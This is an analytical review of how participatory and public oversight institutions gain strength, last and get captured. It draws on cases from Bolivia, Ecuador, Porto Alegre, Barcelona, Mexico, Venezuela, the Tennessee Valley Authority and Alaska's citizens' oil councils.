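Falleti and Riofrancos (2018), in *Endogenous Participation*, argue that a movement's place in national politics helps explain why some participatory institutions become strong while others with the same design stay weak. Their article makes the strongest published case that an institution's origins matter, though they don't think origins alone are enough to make it strong.

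In Falleti and Riofrancos's theory, a social movement first mobilises and gets the state to adopt an institution. The movement must then gain a place in politics, through a party or state bodies, while officials write the detailed rules and start to apply them. They call gaining this place political incorporation. Without it, they expect the institution to exist only on paper or to cause more conflict. They therefore describe mobilisation as necessary but not sufficient for a strong institution.

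The study measures strength in three ways. An institution is legitimate if the people it affects think its rules are rightful, efficacious if people follow those rules, and enforced if the state carries out the procedure and makes everyone keep the resulting agreements. These measures are closer to durability than to influence, since a procedure could do well on all three and never stop a project.

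### Indigenous consultation in Bolivia and Ecuador

Falleti and Riofrancos study prior consultation, which requires the state to consult Indigenous communities before it allows a project, such as a gas well, that could affect their land. The procedure comes from a 1989 convention of the International Labour Organization, so it began in much the same form in every country that ratified the convention. Bolivia and Ecuador are hard tests of the procedure because both depended heavily on oil or gas exports and had a financial reason to cut consultations short.

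Bolivia ratified the convention in 1991, a year after lowland Indigenous groups marched for "territory and dignity". Consultations remained sporadic, partly because no rules specified who should run them or when. In 2005, after mass protests over gas policy, Congress passed a law that made consultation mandatory for gas and oil projects and put three ministries in charge of it. Evo Morales and the Movement for Socialism (MAS), a party formed out of peasant and coca growers' organisations, took office the next year with strong Indigenous support. The government then began to consult regularly, holding 58 consultations on gas extraction between 2007 and 2017.

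Ecuador's national Indigenous confederation, CONAIE, was one of the strongest social movements in Latin America in the 1990s. It helped force out a president in 1997, and the following year the country ratified ILO Convention 169 and put consultation with Indigenous peoples into a new constitution. But CONAIE's party, Pachakutik, then lost much of its support, and Rafael Correa won the presidency in 2006 without depending on it. Correa regulated participation by decree, and a 2008 decree on environmental decisions didn't contain the word "consult". Before an auction of oil blocks in the southern Amazon in 2012, the government consulted only 15% of the affected Indigenous population.

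To explain the difference, Falleti and Riofrancos use process tracing, which means reconstructing the events in a case and looking for evidence that each one led to the next. In the drafting of Bolivia's 2005 law, for example, the president's bill and the MAS proposal had each given consultation about one sentence. The final law covered it at length, as proposed by a legal organisation that worked closely with the country's main Indigenous organisations. That text would be hard to explain without the movement's influence.

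Evidence like this can show how something happened in one country, but not how often it happens elsewhere. Comparing the two countries also tests only half of the theory, because movements won prior consultation in both. The comparison can show whether incorporation matters, but not whether mobilisation does. For evidence on mobilisation, Falleti and Riofrancos rely on earlier research on places such as Peru and Mexico, where governments mostly imposed participatory institutions and the results were weak. They also suspect that randomised trials find small effects because the communities never asked for the institutions, but the trials can't test that explanation.

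The size of the Indigenous electorate could explain much of the contrast between Bolivia and Ecuador. About 40% of Bolivians identified as Indigenous, compared with 7% of Ecuadorians, although estimates for Ecuador that include people of mixed descent go as high as 38%. Correa could win without CONAIE, but MAS needed Indigenous votes, which might explain both why the movement got into government in Bolivia and why the government kept consulting communities.

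The theory is also somewhat circular, because Falleti and Riofrancos list prior consultation itself as one of the signs of incorporation. Their figures on representation avoid this problem. Indigenous people held 25% of seats in Bolivia's lower house in 2011, but only 5% of seats in Ecuador's congress in 2013.

The Bolivian communities approved gas extraction in all 58 consultations. Perhaps the talks produced terms they could accept. Companies agreed to pay compensation, some of which went into schools and clinics, and well-organised communities had real discussions about the projects. But refusing may not have been realistic. Indigenous organisations had asked Congress to make the consultations binding, and it hadn't. A 2007 decree also made the gas companies pay for the consultations, which the presidency was originally meant to fund. Falleti and Riofrancos think that incorporation can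 range from cooperation to co-optation and still produce a strong institution, so their evidence is much more about durability than about capture.

### Later events in both countries

By 2017, Bolivia's consultations had survived one serious government attempt to restrict them. In 2015, after gas prices fell, the government issued decrees that limited their length, capped compensation and allowed extraction in national parks. Morales complained about "wasting so much time" on consultations. Even so, at least 15 were under way between 2014 and early 2017. Falleti and Riofrancos conclude that communities valued the procedure so highly that the government found it very difficult to reverse.

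Their article leaves out the long conflict over a road through TIPNIS, an Indigenous territory and national park, saying the conflict would need its own article. Consultation had not spread to mining, and opposition from the mining sector helped defeat a general consultation law in 2014. By then, Bolivia's two main Indigenous organisations had split into factions for and against the government. Incorporation may have protected consultation in one industry while dividing the movement that had won it.

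MAS has since lost power twice. Morales resigned in November 2019 after a disputed election, and the party won again in 2020 but lost the presidency in 2025 after splitting. Falleti and Riofrancos argue that legitimacy keeps an institution going once its original coalition has gone, so if they are right, consultation should outlast the party. The share of new projects that went ahead without a consultation would be a better test of this than the number of consultations, because Bolivia's gas production has fallen steeply since the mid-2010s and fewer new wells mean fewer occasions to consult.

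Routine consultation remained weak in Ecuador, but failures to consult properly became a powerful argument in court. In April 2019, a court in Pastaza province ruled that the government had not properly consulted the Waorani people in 2012 before offering their land for oil exploration, and an appeal court upheld the ruling that July. In 2023, Ecuadorians voted by about 59% to 41% to stop drilling in an oil block in Yasuní National Park, where Indigenous and environmental groups had objected to the government's consultation ten years earlier. The government then missed the one-year deadline for ending production.

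Falleti and Riofrancos expected conflict where a movement remained outside government, and Ecuador has had a lot of conflict. Their theory gives less reason to expect the outsiders to win. But the Waorani blocked a project using a supposedly weak right, while Bolivia's stronger procedure ended in approval every time. The Waorani could do this because the constitution guaranteed the right and they were organised enough to sue, so their victory fits a combination of the legal-footing and constituency hypotheses.

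### Porto Alegre after the Workers' Party

Porto Alegre went through both of the steps in Falleti and Riofrancos's theory. Neighbourhood associations had demanded a say over the city budget, and the Workers' Party brought many of their activists into city government, which it ran from 1989 to 2004. Residents of 16 districts voted each year on priorities such as housing and street paving. A council of their representatives then worked out an investment plan with officials. For most of the 1990s, the city carried out nearly everything in the plan:

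| Period | Party in office | Projects that residents had chosen |
|---|---|---|
| 1992–1999 | Workers' Party | City completed 97% on average |
| 2001–2004 | Workers' Party | City completed 77% on average |
| 2005–2010 | Other parties | City completed fewer than half |
| 2013–2019 | Other parties | 91% of demands were overdue |

The last figure measures delays, so it isn't directly comparable with the others. The decline began under the Workers' Party, during a budget crisis in the early 2000s, but it became much worse after the party lost the 2004 election.

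The new mayor, José Fogaça, had promised to keep participatory budgeting and did keep the meetings. But Brazilian mayors don't have to spend what the budget sets aside, and in 2005 the city spent only R$109 million of the R$338 million it had budgeted for public investment. Fogaça's government also promoted a separate programme in which residents, charities and businesses were supposed to find resources for local projects themselves. One of its designers said it would involve no voting and no delegates.

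Fogaça weakened participatory budgeting with the same powers that Workers' Party mayors had used to make it effective. Those mayors had chosen to follow residents' priorities, and nothing required their successors to do the same. A statute might have helped, though one that only required the city to hold assemblies would not have made it pave the streets residents asked for.

The number of neighbourhood associations had grown from 240 in 1986 to 600 in 2000, giving the procedure a large potential constituency, but success had changed how these associations worked. Protests, land occupations and petitions aimed at the city fell from more than 30 a year in 1986–1988 to about 10 a year in 1996–1998, since attending an assembly had become a better way to get things built. In the district of Partenon, an independent council of associations came to spend nearly all its time on the budget. City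 governments and politicians hired many of the most experienced activists. Other activists were busy running nurseries under contract to the city, and some became reluctant to criticise it.

Porto Alegre therefore only partly supports the idea that a programme creates its own defenders. Participatory budgeting encouraged people to form associations, but gave them less reason to practise the pressure tactics they would need under a hostile mayor. Incorporation may have strengthened the institution in the 1990s but left it with a weaker constituency in the following decade.

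As fewer projects were built, many residents stopped attending, and protest didn't return to its earlier level. In 2017 a new mayor, Nelson Marchezan Júnior, suspended the selection of new projects. Regular meetings had resumed by 2023, but officials now offered residents a "menu" of projects and often rejected other ideas on technical grounds. Each district had R$652,000 to allocate that year, while each city councillor could direct R$1.4 million to projects of their choice. Residents who needed a repair, such as to a broken water main, therefore had good reason to phone a councillor instead of going to a meeting.

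Bua and Bussu suggest that participation led by movements can turn into participation led by officials, and they give Porto Alegre as a possible example. The participatory budgeting program there still meets but has lost most of its power.

### Barcelona and Nantes

In Barcelona, movements took over a system of participation that officials had built, while in Nantes, in western France, officials kept control. Bua, Bussu and Davies (2023), in *Democracy-Driven Governance and Governance-Driven Democratisation in Barcelona and Nantes*, explain why two cities that started out similar diverged. Both had centre-left mayors for decades, moved from older industries to services, and consulted residents extensively, mainly to improve policies and win consent for them.

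They diverged after the 2008 financial crisis. Nantes's growing population and tax base protected it from the worst spending cuts. The Socialists remained in office and kept running consultations, but many activists, including opponents of a planned airport, stayed away because they saw little chance of changing anything.

Barcelona suffered much more, with unemployment reaching 18.6% in 2012 and mass protests against evictions and spending cuts. Barcelona en Comú, a coalition that grew out of those protests, won the 2015 city election, and the housing campaigner Ada Colau became mayor. Her government tied participation to the movements' demands on matters such as housing and tourism. It had no majority, national rules restricted its spending, and many of its members had little experience of running a city.

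On these facts, official-led participation has lasted longer, but in Nantes it never faced a hostile government. Barcelona's older consultations and advisory councils did face a less sympathetic one under Xavier Trias, the conservative mayor from 2011 to 2015, who neither abolished them nor invested in them. They survived, although critics had regarded them as hollow for years. So in Barcelona, as in Porto Alegre, a new government found it easier to neglect participatory bodies than to close them.

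Bua and colleagues call a change of government the "litmus test" for Barcelona's newer, movement-led participation. Similar experiments in many other Spanish cities had ended when the government changed. Barcelona's government changed in June 2023, when the Socialist Jaume Collboni replaced Colau as mayor. The part that has most clearly lasted is Decidim, an online platform that the city launched in 2016 and still uses for consultations. Its future no longer depends on one mayor because it is free software that other cities and organisations have adopted.

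When Barcelona en Comú went into opposition, the movements lost more than the Decidim platform did. They lost the direct route into city government that, according to Bua and colleagues, had set Barcelona apart from Nantes. A city can use Decidim just as easily for consultations in which officials decide what to ask.

Decidim's survival under Collboni is weak evidence that it would survive a mayor who wanted to get rid of it. Collboni's party had governed in coalition with Colau's party, Barcelona en Comú, since 2019, and Barcelona en Comú's councillors voted to make him mayor.

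Bua and colleagues see a dilemma in how formal to make the rules of participation. The next government can easily ignore rules that are too loose, but rules that are too rigid may turn participation into a ritual that approves decisions officials have already made. They think continuing alliances with movements could guard against this, but in both Barcelona and Porto Alegre the movements had lost strength by the time they were needed.

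### Colombia's planning councils

Colombia's planning councils had almost the opposite history to Porto Alegre's participatory budget, since the state founded them and citizens kept them going. According to LATINNO's *Territorial Planning Councils*, the 1991 constitution established the local and regional councils, and later laws set out how they work. Citizens, civil society groups and the private sector use them to discuss a local or regional government's draft development plan and suggest changes, which the government can consider in the final version.

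In *Society-driven Participatory Institutions*, Mayka (2019) argues that a participatory institution can be strong without enthusiastic state support, contrary to the usual view. In Colombia, civil society groups did the core work of implementing participatory councils, which officials would normally do. Mayka argues that state neglect limited the councils' role in decisions, but that they could still become important in setting the agenda.

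Because the councils appear to be government-created, they are evidence for the constituency hypothesis: people who had not founded an institution cared enough to run it. But the groups also had a constitution to point to, which Porto Alegre's activists lacked. Coding the cases on both questions makes it easier to see what they can and can't separate:

| Institution | Who started it | Legal footing | What happened |
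|---|---|---|---|
| Prior consultation in Bolivia | Movement | Treaty, statute, constitution | Regular for gas projects until at least 2017, always ending in approval |
| Prior consultation in Ecuador | Movement | Treaty, constitution, decrees | Irregular, but opponents have enforced it in court |
| Porto Alegre's participatory budget | Movement with an allied party | Mayors' own decisions | Still meets, with little power |
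| Colombia's planning councils | Government | Constitution, statutes | Civil society kept them going, with a limited say in decisions |

No two rows differ only in who started the institution, so these cases can't isolate the effect of origin. They do suggest that being founded by a movement doesn't guarantee an institution lasting power or real influence.

### When reformers inside the state open the door

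*Pathways towards power shifts* (Fox, Robinson and Hossain, 2023) studies what happens when officials try to strengthen groups outside the state. Fox calls this a "sandwich strategy", because reformers above and citizens below put pressure on the opponents between them. The researchers now think the image is too simple, since opposition often comes from rival agencies or from interests outside the state.

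In 1979, officials in Mexico's authoritarian government began opening thousands of village stores under a food programme and set up about 300 regional councils of residents to oversee deliveries. Some of the officials mainly wanted the councils to stop powerful local people from diverting the food. About a third of the councils became independent of the government. Just over a decade later, they had enough allies in congress to block a finance ministry proposal to end the programme. Thirty years after the programme began, a third of the councils were still independent, even though they had lost their allies inside the government.

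These councils are a serious problem for the claim that a strong participatory institution needs a movement to bring it about. Falleti and Riofrancos could reply that the councils became strong only after they turned into a movement. That may be true, but in this case the institution came first and produced the movement. The other two thirds of the councils never became independent, so officials who copied the design should not expect the same result everywhere.

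Fox and colleagues considered about 75 similar cases across Latin America, Asia and Africa and kept 19, with no more than two from any country. They rejected most of the others because officials had promised participation without doing anything practical to make it safer or easier for people to organise. Excluded groups or their allies gained power in 12 of the 19 cases, according to the study's list of outcomes, though the figure in its abstract is half. The 19 cases can't show how often such reforms succeed, because nobody knows how many cases there are in total.

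To find patterns, the researchers used qualitative comparative analysis (QCA). In the version they chose, each case gets a 1 or a 0 for each condition and for the outcome. A condition is necessary if it is present in every case with the outcome, and sufficient if every case that has it also has the outcome. Four invented oversight boards show how this works:

| Board | Rests on a statute | Has active supporters | Survived |
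|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In these cases, active supporters are both necessary and sufficient for survival, while a statute is neither. With so few cases, however, one coding decision can change that conclusion. If a researcher found that board B is still meeting and changed its survival code from 0 to 1, supporters would no longer be necessary and a statute would be sufficient.

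Qualitative comparative analysis is useful when an outcome requires several conditions to occur together, a pattern that statistical methods struggle to detect in small samples. Fox and colleagues used four conditions: what triggered the reform, how much officials opened up to the public, how much people organised in response, and how much opposition they met. Each condition is coded 1 or 0, which gives 16 possible combinations, so the 19 cases average little more than one per combination.

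All 12 successes had reformers inside the bureaucracy and an "intensive" opening, meaning one that reached many people and gave them something substantial, such as money or real oversight powers. Almost all also had intensive collective action. All seven failures ran into serious obstacles, whether active resistance or the reformers' loss of power.

The fact that all 12 successes had intensive openings is stronger evidence that intensity matters if such openings are less common overall. If 80% of openings were intensive and intensity made no difference to the outcome, all 12 successes would still have intensive openings about 7% of the time (0.8¹²). If only half were intensive, the chance would be about 1 in 4,000. The researchers also had to judge intensity separately in each context and could revise their coding during the analysis. They coded the cases independently and consulted specialists,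 but hindsight could still have affected their judgements.

Under the study's definition of success, a gain in power had to last only several years and could count even if a later government reversed it. The study is therefore better evidence that officials can create influential institutions than that those institutions will last.

In six of the 19 cases, citizens' main job was to monitor a public programme, so these six are the closest to public oversight. Three of them succeeded, compared with nine of the other 13. One success was Mexico's food councils. In another, two Indian states held tens of thousands of social audits. These included public hearings and led to the recovery of money and the punishment of corrupt officials. In the third, civil society groups in the Philippines reduced losses of school textbooks by tracking them through the supply chain.

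The three failures were two monitoring efforts in Nigeria, one of school meals and one of social programmes, and the monitoring of health services in Peru. In all three, an election disrupted the work or stopped its expansion. Mexico's councils had more than ten years to find allies in congress before the finance ministry tried to end their programme.

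## Case studies of capture

Some of the officials behind Mexico's food councils wanted them to restrain powerful local people, yet most of the councils never became independent of the government. A body can escape one group and still end up serving another. At least four kinds of group might capture a public oversight institution, and each would leave different evidence:

| Who captures the body | What would reveal it | What else could explain it |
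|---|---|---|
| The industry or agency it oversees | It grows more lenient on cases that are as serious as before | It has lost staff or powers |
| The government | Government supporters get seats ahead of better-qualified critics | Critics don't apply |
| Local elites | Decisions follow the wishes of better-off residents over what poorer residents said privately beforehand | Poorer residents changed their minds after hearing the arguments |
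| The groups that founded it | Founders' members get better treatment than outsiders with similar cases | Founders' members prepare their cases better |

Comparing how an oversight body decides similar cases gives stronger evidence of capture than looking at its funding or membership, though those are easier to observe. The oil industry pays for Alaska's citizen oil councils, for example, but that alone doesn't show whom they serve. Suppose a police board upholds 30% of complaints from members of the coalition that founded it and 15% from everyone else. If outside reviewers who don't know who complained rate the two sets of complaints as equally strong, the founders have probably captured the board.

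### Stigler on industries and their regulators

Discussions of capture by industry usually start with the economist George Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971). Stigler argued that, "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. One example was the US system of quotas on imported oil, which cost consumers at least $5 billion a year. Stigler thought informed voters would reject the quotas in a referendum. But each voter lost too little to study the subject or choose a representative because of it, whereas the oil companies had strong reasons to do both. A politician who refused favours to ten large industries would face determined opposition from all ten and win few votes in return.

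Stigler tested the idea on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking freight from the railways. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. Across 48 states, limits were higher where farmers owned more trucks, roads were better and railways carried freight over longer distances, on which trucks were less of a threat. Other things being equal, a state whose average rail haul was 100 miles longer allowed about 2,900 pounds more on a four-wheeled truck.

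These figures are consistent with a contest between farmers and railways, though they don't show the lobbying itself. The three factors explain about half of the variation in the limits for four-wheeled trucks, but only a quarter for six-wheeled trucks.

The article became famous as the origin of capture theory, although Carrigan and Coglianese's *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* points out that it never used the phrase "regulatory capture". Even admirers think the article claimed too much. An essay in ProMarket, which the University of Chicago's Stigler Center publishes, lists this first among its weaknesses. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) describes Sam Peltzman's less absolute version of the theory, in which a rule can make the public safer on balance and still favour large firms, because they can afford to comply.

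Stigler's argument doesn't depend on who first asked for a regulator. Economists had long complained that the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated American railways and later trucks, favoured the railways. Farmers' organisations had campaigned for railway regulation for years before Congress created the commission in 1887, though historians disagree about how much the railways wanted it too. If the farmers count as founders, their role didn't prevent the railways from capturing the commission. Stigler thought it pointless to preach to the commissioners, and wrote that only a change in the commission's political support would change it.

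Stigler's data on occupational licensing weakly suggest that organised opponents can do this. Professions often want licensing because it keeps out competitors. Most professions serve the general public, but vets serve livestock farmers, who are easier to organise. States with more livestock relative to their rural population began licensing vets later. The licensing results are weak overall, and more than half of the estimates in the main analysis are not statistically significant. Still, the result for vets is consistent with Fung and Wright's argument that participation needs lasting countervailing power.

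### Co-optation in the Tennessee Valley

Congress created the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) in 1933 to control floods, produce electricity and develop a poor region of the American South. Its leaders promised to work with local people and institutions instead of ruling from Washington. In *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949), the sociologist Philip Selznick examined what came of that promise.

Selznick defined "cooptation" as bringing new people into an organisation's leadership or policymaking as a way of "averting threats to its stability or existence" (quoted in Betz 1964, *Philip Selznick*). The term covers newcomers who get a great deal of power as well as critics who are quieted without getting any. Selznick found both at the TVA.

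Ordinary residents took part through community groups and other voluntary associations. These groups helped carry out the agency's programmes and made it look accountable, but they had little control over its policies. Selznick, quoted by Loyola University Chicago, described this as a "sharing of the burdens of and responsibility for power, rather than power itself". The agency kept the power, including the power to make families leave their homes for the Norris Dam.

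The region's agricultural colleges gained much more from the TVA, which let them run its farm programme. In return, they gave the new agency political support it badly needed. The colleges had close ties to the Farm Bureau, which mostly represented better-off farmers, and Selznick argued that they also changed the TVA's policies. The TVA came to side with them against other federal agencies that were trying to help poor farmers, and it cut back its plans to keep land around its reservoirs in public ownership.

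The TVA still exists, so the bargain may have been good for its durability. The case also shows that counting participants can mislead, since a list of all the local bodies that worked with the TVA would make the programme look very participatory. *Power Plays*, a later reanalysis of the TVA's early history, criticises Selznick's explanation and puts more weight on conflicts within the New Deal and on outright domination.

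No movement of poor farmers had won a role in the Tennessee Valley Authority's farm programme. Such a movement might have kept the land-grant colleges from dominating the programme, but one cannot tell from this case.

### What almost 500 studies found about local elites

Mansuri and Rao reviewed almost 500 studies of participatory development and decentralisation for the World Bank, which had put almost $85 billion into local participatory development over the previous decade. They call participation organic when citizens organise it themselves, sometimes in opposition to the government, and induced when governments and donors promote it through policies and projects.

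They found that participants tend to be male, wealthier, better educated, of higher social status and better connected politically. Poor people often benefit less than their better-off neighbours. Capture tends to be worse in places that are poor or remote, where few people can read, or where castes, races or sexes are very unequal.

But elites can run a body without capturing it. In a study of Indonesia's Urban Poverty Project, community boards that elites dominated delivered more to the poor than boards that looked more equal. The communities in that study were unusually cohesive, which may have made their elites more generous. In Jamaica, projects paid for by a social investment fund matched what most residents had wanted in only two of five communities, yet about 80% of the people surveyed said they were satisfied. Local leaders may have understood their communities' needs better than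 most residents did. Jean-Philippe Platteau and Frédéric Gaspart are more suspicious, because poor villagers may be afraid to criticise a project that powerful neighbours chose.

A researcher can avoid some of this problem by asking people what they want before the money arrives. Mansuri and Rao knew of only one published study of public projects that had done this. It found substantial capture by local leaders when villages proposed projects, but only in more unequal villages whose residents were less politically active.

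Outside money can also change who controls an existing group. A project in rural Kenya gave training and farm supplies to small self-help groups, most of whose members were poor women with little education. It spent an average of $674 on each group, when a typical comparison group had $243 in assets. Better-educated people with formal jobs then joined and took over leadership positions. Older women, who were among the most vulnerable members, were disproportionately likely to leave. A grant can therefore make even a locally run group worth taking over. A police board founded by a movement might face a similar takeover once its members are paid.

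Public monitoring has a mixed record of preventing such losses. In Indonesia, the economist Benjamin Olken randomly assigned some villages to have residents check the spending on a new road and others to face a guaranteed government audit. The audits cut missing spending by about 8 percentage points, but they also led officials to hire more relatives of the people running the project. Residents' checks reduced the theft of wages, perhaps because residents knew who had worked. They did not reduce the much larger losses of materials, so their overall effect was negligible. A citizens' board with no technical staff would probably also miss wrongdoing that takes expertise to see.

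The review can't show that government-created bodies are easier to capture than movement-founded ones. Mansuri and Rao left out most research on organic participation, which donors had not been funding, so they had no similar set of movement-founded bodies for comparison. Elites might dominate those just as often, since educated people with free time and good connections have an advantage in movements too.

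The line between the two kinds is also blurry. Mansuri and Rao treat Porto Alegre's participatory budget as a successful case of induced participation because a city government ran it, even though they trace the Brazilian reforms to long campaigns by social movements. It counts as movement-founded under the definition used here. Reclassifying a few prominent successes like this one could change the result of any comparison.

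Officials who promote induced participation often have to build institutions that threaten their own advantages. In *Rethinking Participatory Development*, de Gramont (2013) describes induced participation as a top-down effort to get citizens to stand up to the people in power, and thinks it is unlikely to work without support from at least part of the state. Movements don't have this conflict of interest at the start, but they may acquire it once their leaders hold office.

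### Government control in Venezuela and Ecuador

In *Participatory Mechanisms in Bolivia, Ecuador and Venezuela*, the political scientist Claudio Balderacchi (2015) compared three left-wing governments that had promised to give citizens more power. Balderacchi argues that a body is more likely to stay independent if, when it was founded, organised citizens demanded participation and the government needed their support. Groups that want to participate will watch how officials design the body, but officials can ignore them if they pose no threat.

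| Country | Demands for participation at the founding | Did the government depend on those making them? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venezuela | Weak or fragmented | No | Government controlled which councils got recognition |
| Ecuador | Strong | No | People close to the government won important posts |
| Bolivia | Strong | Yes | Movements influenced laws, but only the government's supporters took part |

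Venezuela's communal councils let residents choose local projects, such as road repairs, and the central government usually paid for them. An urban council covered 150 to 400 families, and everyone over 15 could vote in its assembly. By September 2013 there were more than 40,000 councils. In the 1980s, a neighbourhood movement pressed for more participation, but it lost momentum after winning the right to elect mayors and governors directly. More radical groups were too divided to put much pressure on President Hugo Chávez.

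A council could receive central funds only if a ministry registered it. Members of one unregistered council told Balderacchi that officials found technical faults in applications from opposition areas or didn't process them. An organisation of excluded councils put the number refused registration at 2,400. In Baruta, an opposition-run part of Caracas, only about a quarter of existing councils had managed to register.

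The membership figures are more ambiguous. In one survey, 34% of councils consisted entirely of government supporters and 2% entirely of opponents. Some opponents may have stayed away because they disliked the socialist language, which would produce a similar imbalance even if no official excluded them. Refused registrations are better evidence of capture by the government, because the people turned away had tried to take part. The government also didn't need councils to be entirely loyal, since assemblies decided by simple majority.

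Ecuador's Council of Citizen Participation and Social Control is closer to a public oversight institution. The 2008 constitution charged it with making the state more accountable and gave it a central role in appointing senior officials, including the prosecutor general, the ombudsman and the electoral authorities. Candidates for the council's own seven seats took a written test and submitted their CVs. Most of the members chosen in 2010 reportedly had ties to President Rafael Correa's government or shared its politics, even though this selection process looks impartial.

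In 2011, Galo Chiriboga, a former minister under Correa, became prosecutor general through a selection process that the council supervised. The prosecutor's duties include investigating crimes by the president. A technical committee had ranked the candidates, and later revisions moved Chiriboga into first place. One of the council's own members publicly criticised the process and said that some of the people running it worked for Correa's party. Volunteers could observe the process but had no significant power to change it.

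Public demand for participation was ample in Ecuador. Protesters who helped bring down a president in 2005 had called for more direct democracy, but they were loosely organised. The Indigenous movement was better organised, but its candidate won only about 2% of the vote in the 2006 presidential election. Correa could therefore ignore both groups at little political risk.

The council survived because of its legal basis but did not remain independent. In 2018, after Correa had left office, voters approved a referendum proposal to remove its members, and the legislature chose a temporary council from the new president's nominees. In 2023, voters rejected a proposal to take away its power over appointments. Any government benefits from controlling a body that chooses prosecutors, so a strong legal basis may give politicians a reason to capture such a body instead of closing it.

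### Founders in control in Bolivia

Bolivia's National Coordination for Change (CONALCAM) had no legal basis. It brought together ministers, the governing party (MAS), the peasant unions and coca growers that had founded the party, and other organisations that supported President Evo Morales. CONALCAM began as a way to defend the new government's reforms. It later discussed important bills before the legislature saw them, and MAS legislators then worked to pass the versions it had agreed.

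Only organisations that supported the government could take part in CONALCAM. No law set its membership, so outsiders had no rule they could cite to claim a seat. This makes it the clearest case here of a movement's own organisations dominating a participatory body that their party's election victory had made possible. They seem to have dominated it from the start, rather than through the gradual takeover by leaders that Michels described.

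Balderacchi nevertheless considers Bolivia the most democratic of the three cases. The organisations could press their own demands, national leaders regularly consulted local branches, and the government didn't use CONALCAM to weaken other institutions. The member organisations also represented a large part of the population, so calling them a narrow group is debatable. But people outside them had no voice in CONALCAM, where many laws took shape.

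Two large Indigenous organisations left the Unity Pact, the alliance at the core of CONALCAM, after the conflict over the road through the TIPNIS reserve. Coca growers, who were Morales's base, largely supported the road. The founding coalition had split, and the faction closer to the president kept its place.

It is also unclear whether the movements or the government controlled CONALCAM. In December 2010, the government cut fuel subsidies without consulting the movements. Prices jumped, some of Morales's core supporters joined the discontent, and the government reversed the decision within days. The reversal shows that the government depended on these groups. But they won by threatening to withdraw their support and by protesting in the streets, so the episode is weak evidence of how much power CONALCAM gave them.

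### Protection that depends on the threat

Three countries are too few to settle whether both of Balderacchi's conditions matter. Ecuador and Bolivia both had strong demands for participation, so the contrast between them is evidence that a government's dependence on movements makes a difference. Venezuela lacked both conditions. No country had a government that depended on organised groups which weren't asking for participation, so the separate effect of public demand remains unknown. The bodies are also hard to compare because they did very different jobs. One was an informal meeting of allies, while another was a council that appoints prosecutors.

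Even so, the cases suggest that founders can protect a body from the government as long as the government needs them. In Ecuador, the founders had demanded participation, but that was not enough to protect the body. Founders whom the government needs can also keep other people out, as they did in Bolivia. When a movement founds a body, it therefore seems to change who is best placed to capture it more than it reduces the overall risk of capture. It is less clear whether founders can keep an industry out, because Stigler's evidence concerns organised opposition in general, and the three Latin American bodies mainly dealt with governments.

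The remedies therefore differ. A board created by a mayor needs organised outsiders who can make trouble for a mayor who fills the seats with loyalists. A board won by campaigners also needs seats for residents who weren't part of the campaign, and a way for them to challenge its decisions. Both safeguards probably belong in the rules that create the board, because the coalition that won it may later be strong enough to refuse to share control.

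## Earlier public oversight of science and hazardous technology

The rules that create a public body also affect whether it can get the information it needs to oversee an oil terminal or a nuclear plant. Residents can see whether the city has paved a street, but not whether the liner under a storage tank has cracked. The company holds that information, so the rules need to give the body a right to see it and money for people who can interpret it.

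Attempts to give the public some say over science and dangerous technology go back to the 1970s. Pressure from activists led to some of the resulting bodies, and legislators set up others without much public demand.

### Alaska's oil councils

In 1987, a few people from the fishing town of Cordova, Alaska, asked the Alyeska Pipeline Service Company to form a citizens' group to advise it on environmental risks. Alyeska, which runs the Valdez oil terminal for a group of oil companies, refused. In March 1989, the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Prince William Sound and spilled 11 million gallons of crude oil. Alyeska's owners changed its management, and the new president formed the group. *Proposal to establish a nationwide network of Regional Citizen Advisory Councils* (Steiner, 1994) reprints this history from an article by three people at the resulting council.

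The residents set up a non-profit organisation, now called the Prince William Sound Regional Citizens' Advisory Council (PWSRCAC), and spent six months negotiating a contract with the company instead of relying on its goodwill. PWSRCAC's *Contract between the Council and Alyeska* dates the agreement to 8 February 1990. Alyeska promised the council independence, access to its facilities and guaranteed funding, initially $2 million a year, for as long as oil flowed through the pipeline.

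Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act six months later, in August 1990. According to an oral history from PWSRCAC, some of the founders helped to get citizens' councils into the act through an amendment that Senator Frank Murkowski proposed. Organised citizens had demanded this specific body and got it running before the law existed, which makes it a clear movement-founded case.

The act, in the U.S. Code's *Title 33—Navigation and Navigable Waters*, covers Prince William Sound and Cook Inlet, another oil-shipping area in Alaska. The councils can only advise, and they can't sue anyone except to enforce a contract. But their funding is unusually secure. Oil companies must have approved spill plans, and the approval is valid only while the companies fund the councils. Refusing to pay a few million dollars could put their whole operation at risk.

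The act also lets an existing group take the place of the council it describes, as PWSRCAC does, if the Coast Guard certifies the group every year. The drawback is that some of the act's other requirements then don't apply. Otherwise, a panel of industry and government representatives would have to give written reasons within five days for rejecting the council's advice, and federal agencies would have to consult the council before acting.

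The council and Alyeska soon disagreed about secrecy. Congress had modelled the councils on an advisory group at the Sullom Voe oil terminal in Shetland, which met in private. Alyeska wanted to settle disagreements privately too, but the council insisted on open meetings. In Shetland, the local authority controlled the harbour and owned half of the association that managed the terminal, so the oil companies had to take it seriously. Alaska's council had no comparable power, so it probably needed publicity more.

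The council's access to information has mostly worked. Alyeska sends it two reports every morning, one on tanker schedules and one on spill response vessels. But after a fire near a crude oil tank in August 2023, the council asked Alyeska and the state fire marshal for the investigation report. It still hadn't received a copy more than two years later, when it submitted its *2025 Recertification Evaluation* (PWSRCAC, 2025).

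The council says it influenced several decisions. By its own account, spill plans before 1991 covered the area around a leaking ship and the cleaning of beaches, but not oil drifting towards the shore. It says that it pressed for plans to intercept that oil, and that Alaska required all tanker owners to have one by 1 June 1992. The company, Alyeska, has also credited the council with influence, telling Petroleum News that it had helped to bring in more powerful tugs to escort tankers. However, a report from PWSRCAC attributes the final escort system to the state regulator's power to compel it.

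Advice alone has worked less well for the storage tanks at Valdez. Investigations between 2014 and 2017 found cracks and holes in the liners meant to contain leaks. In 2019, the council urged the state to make sure the liners would work. In February 2025, the regulator gave Alyeska until November 2028 to finish inspecting them.

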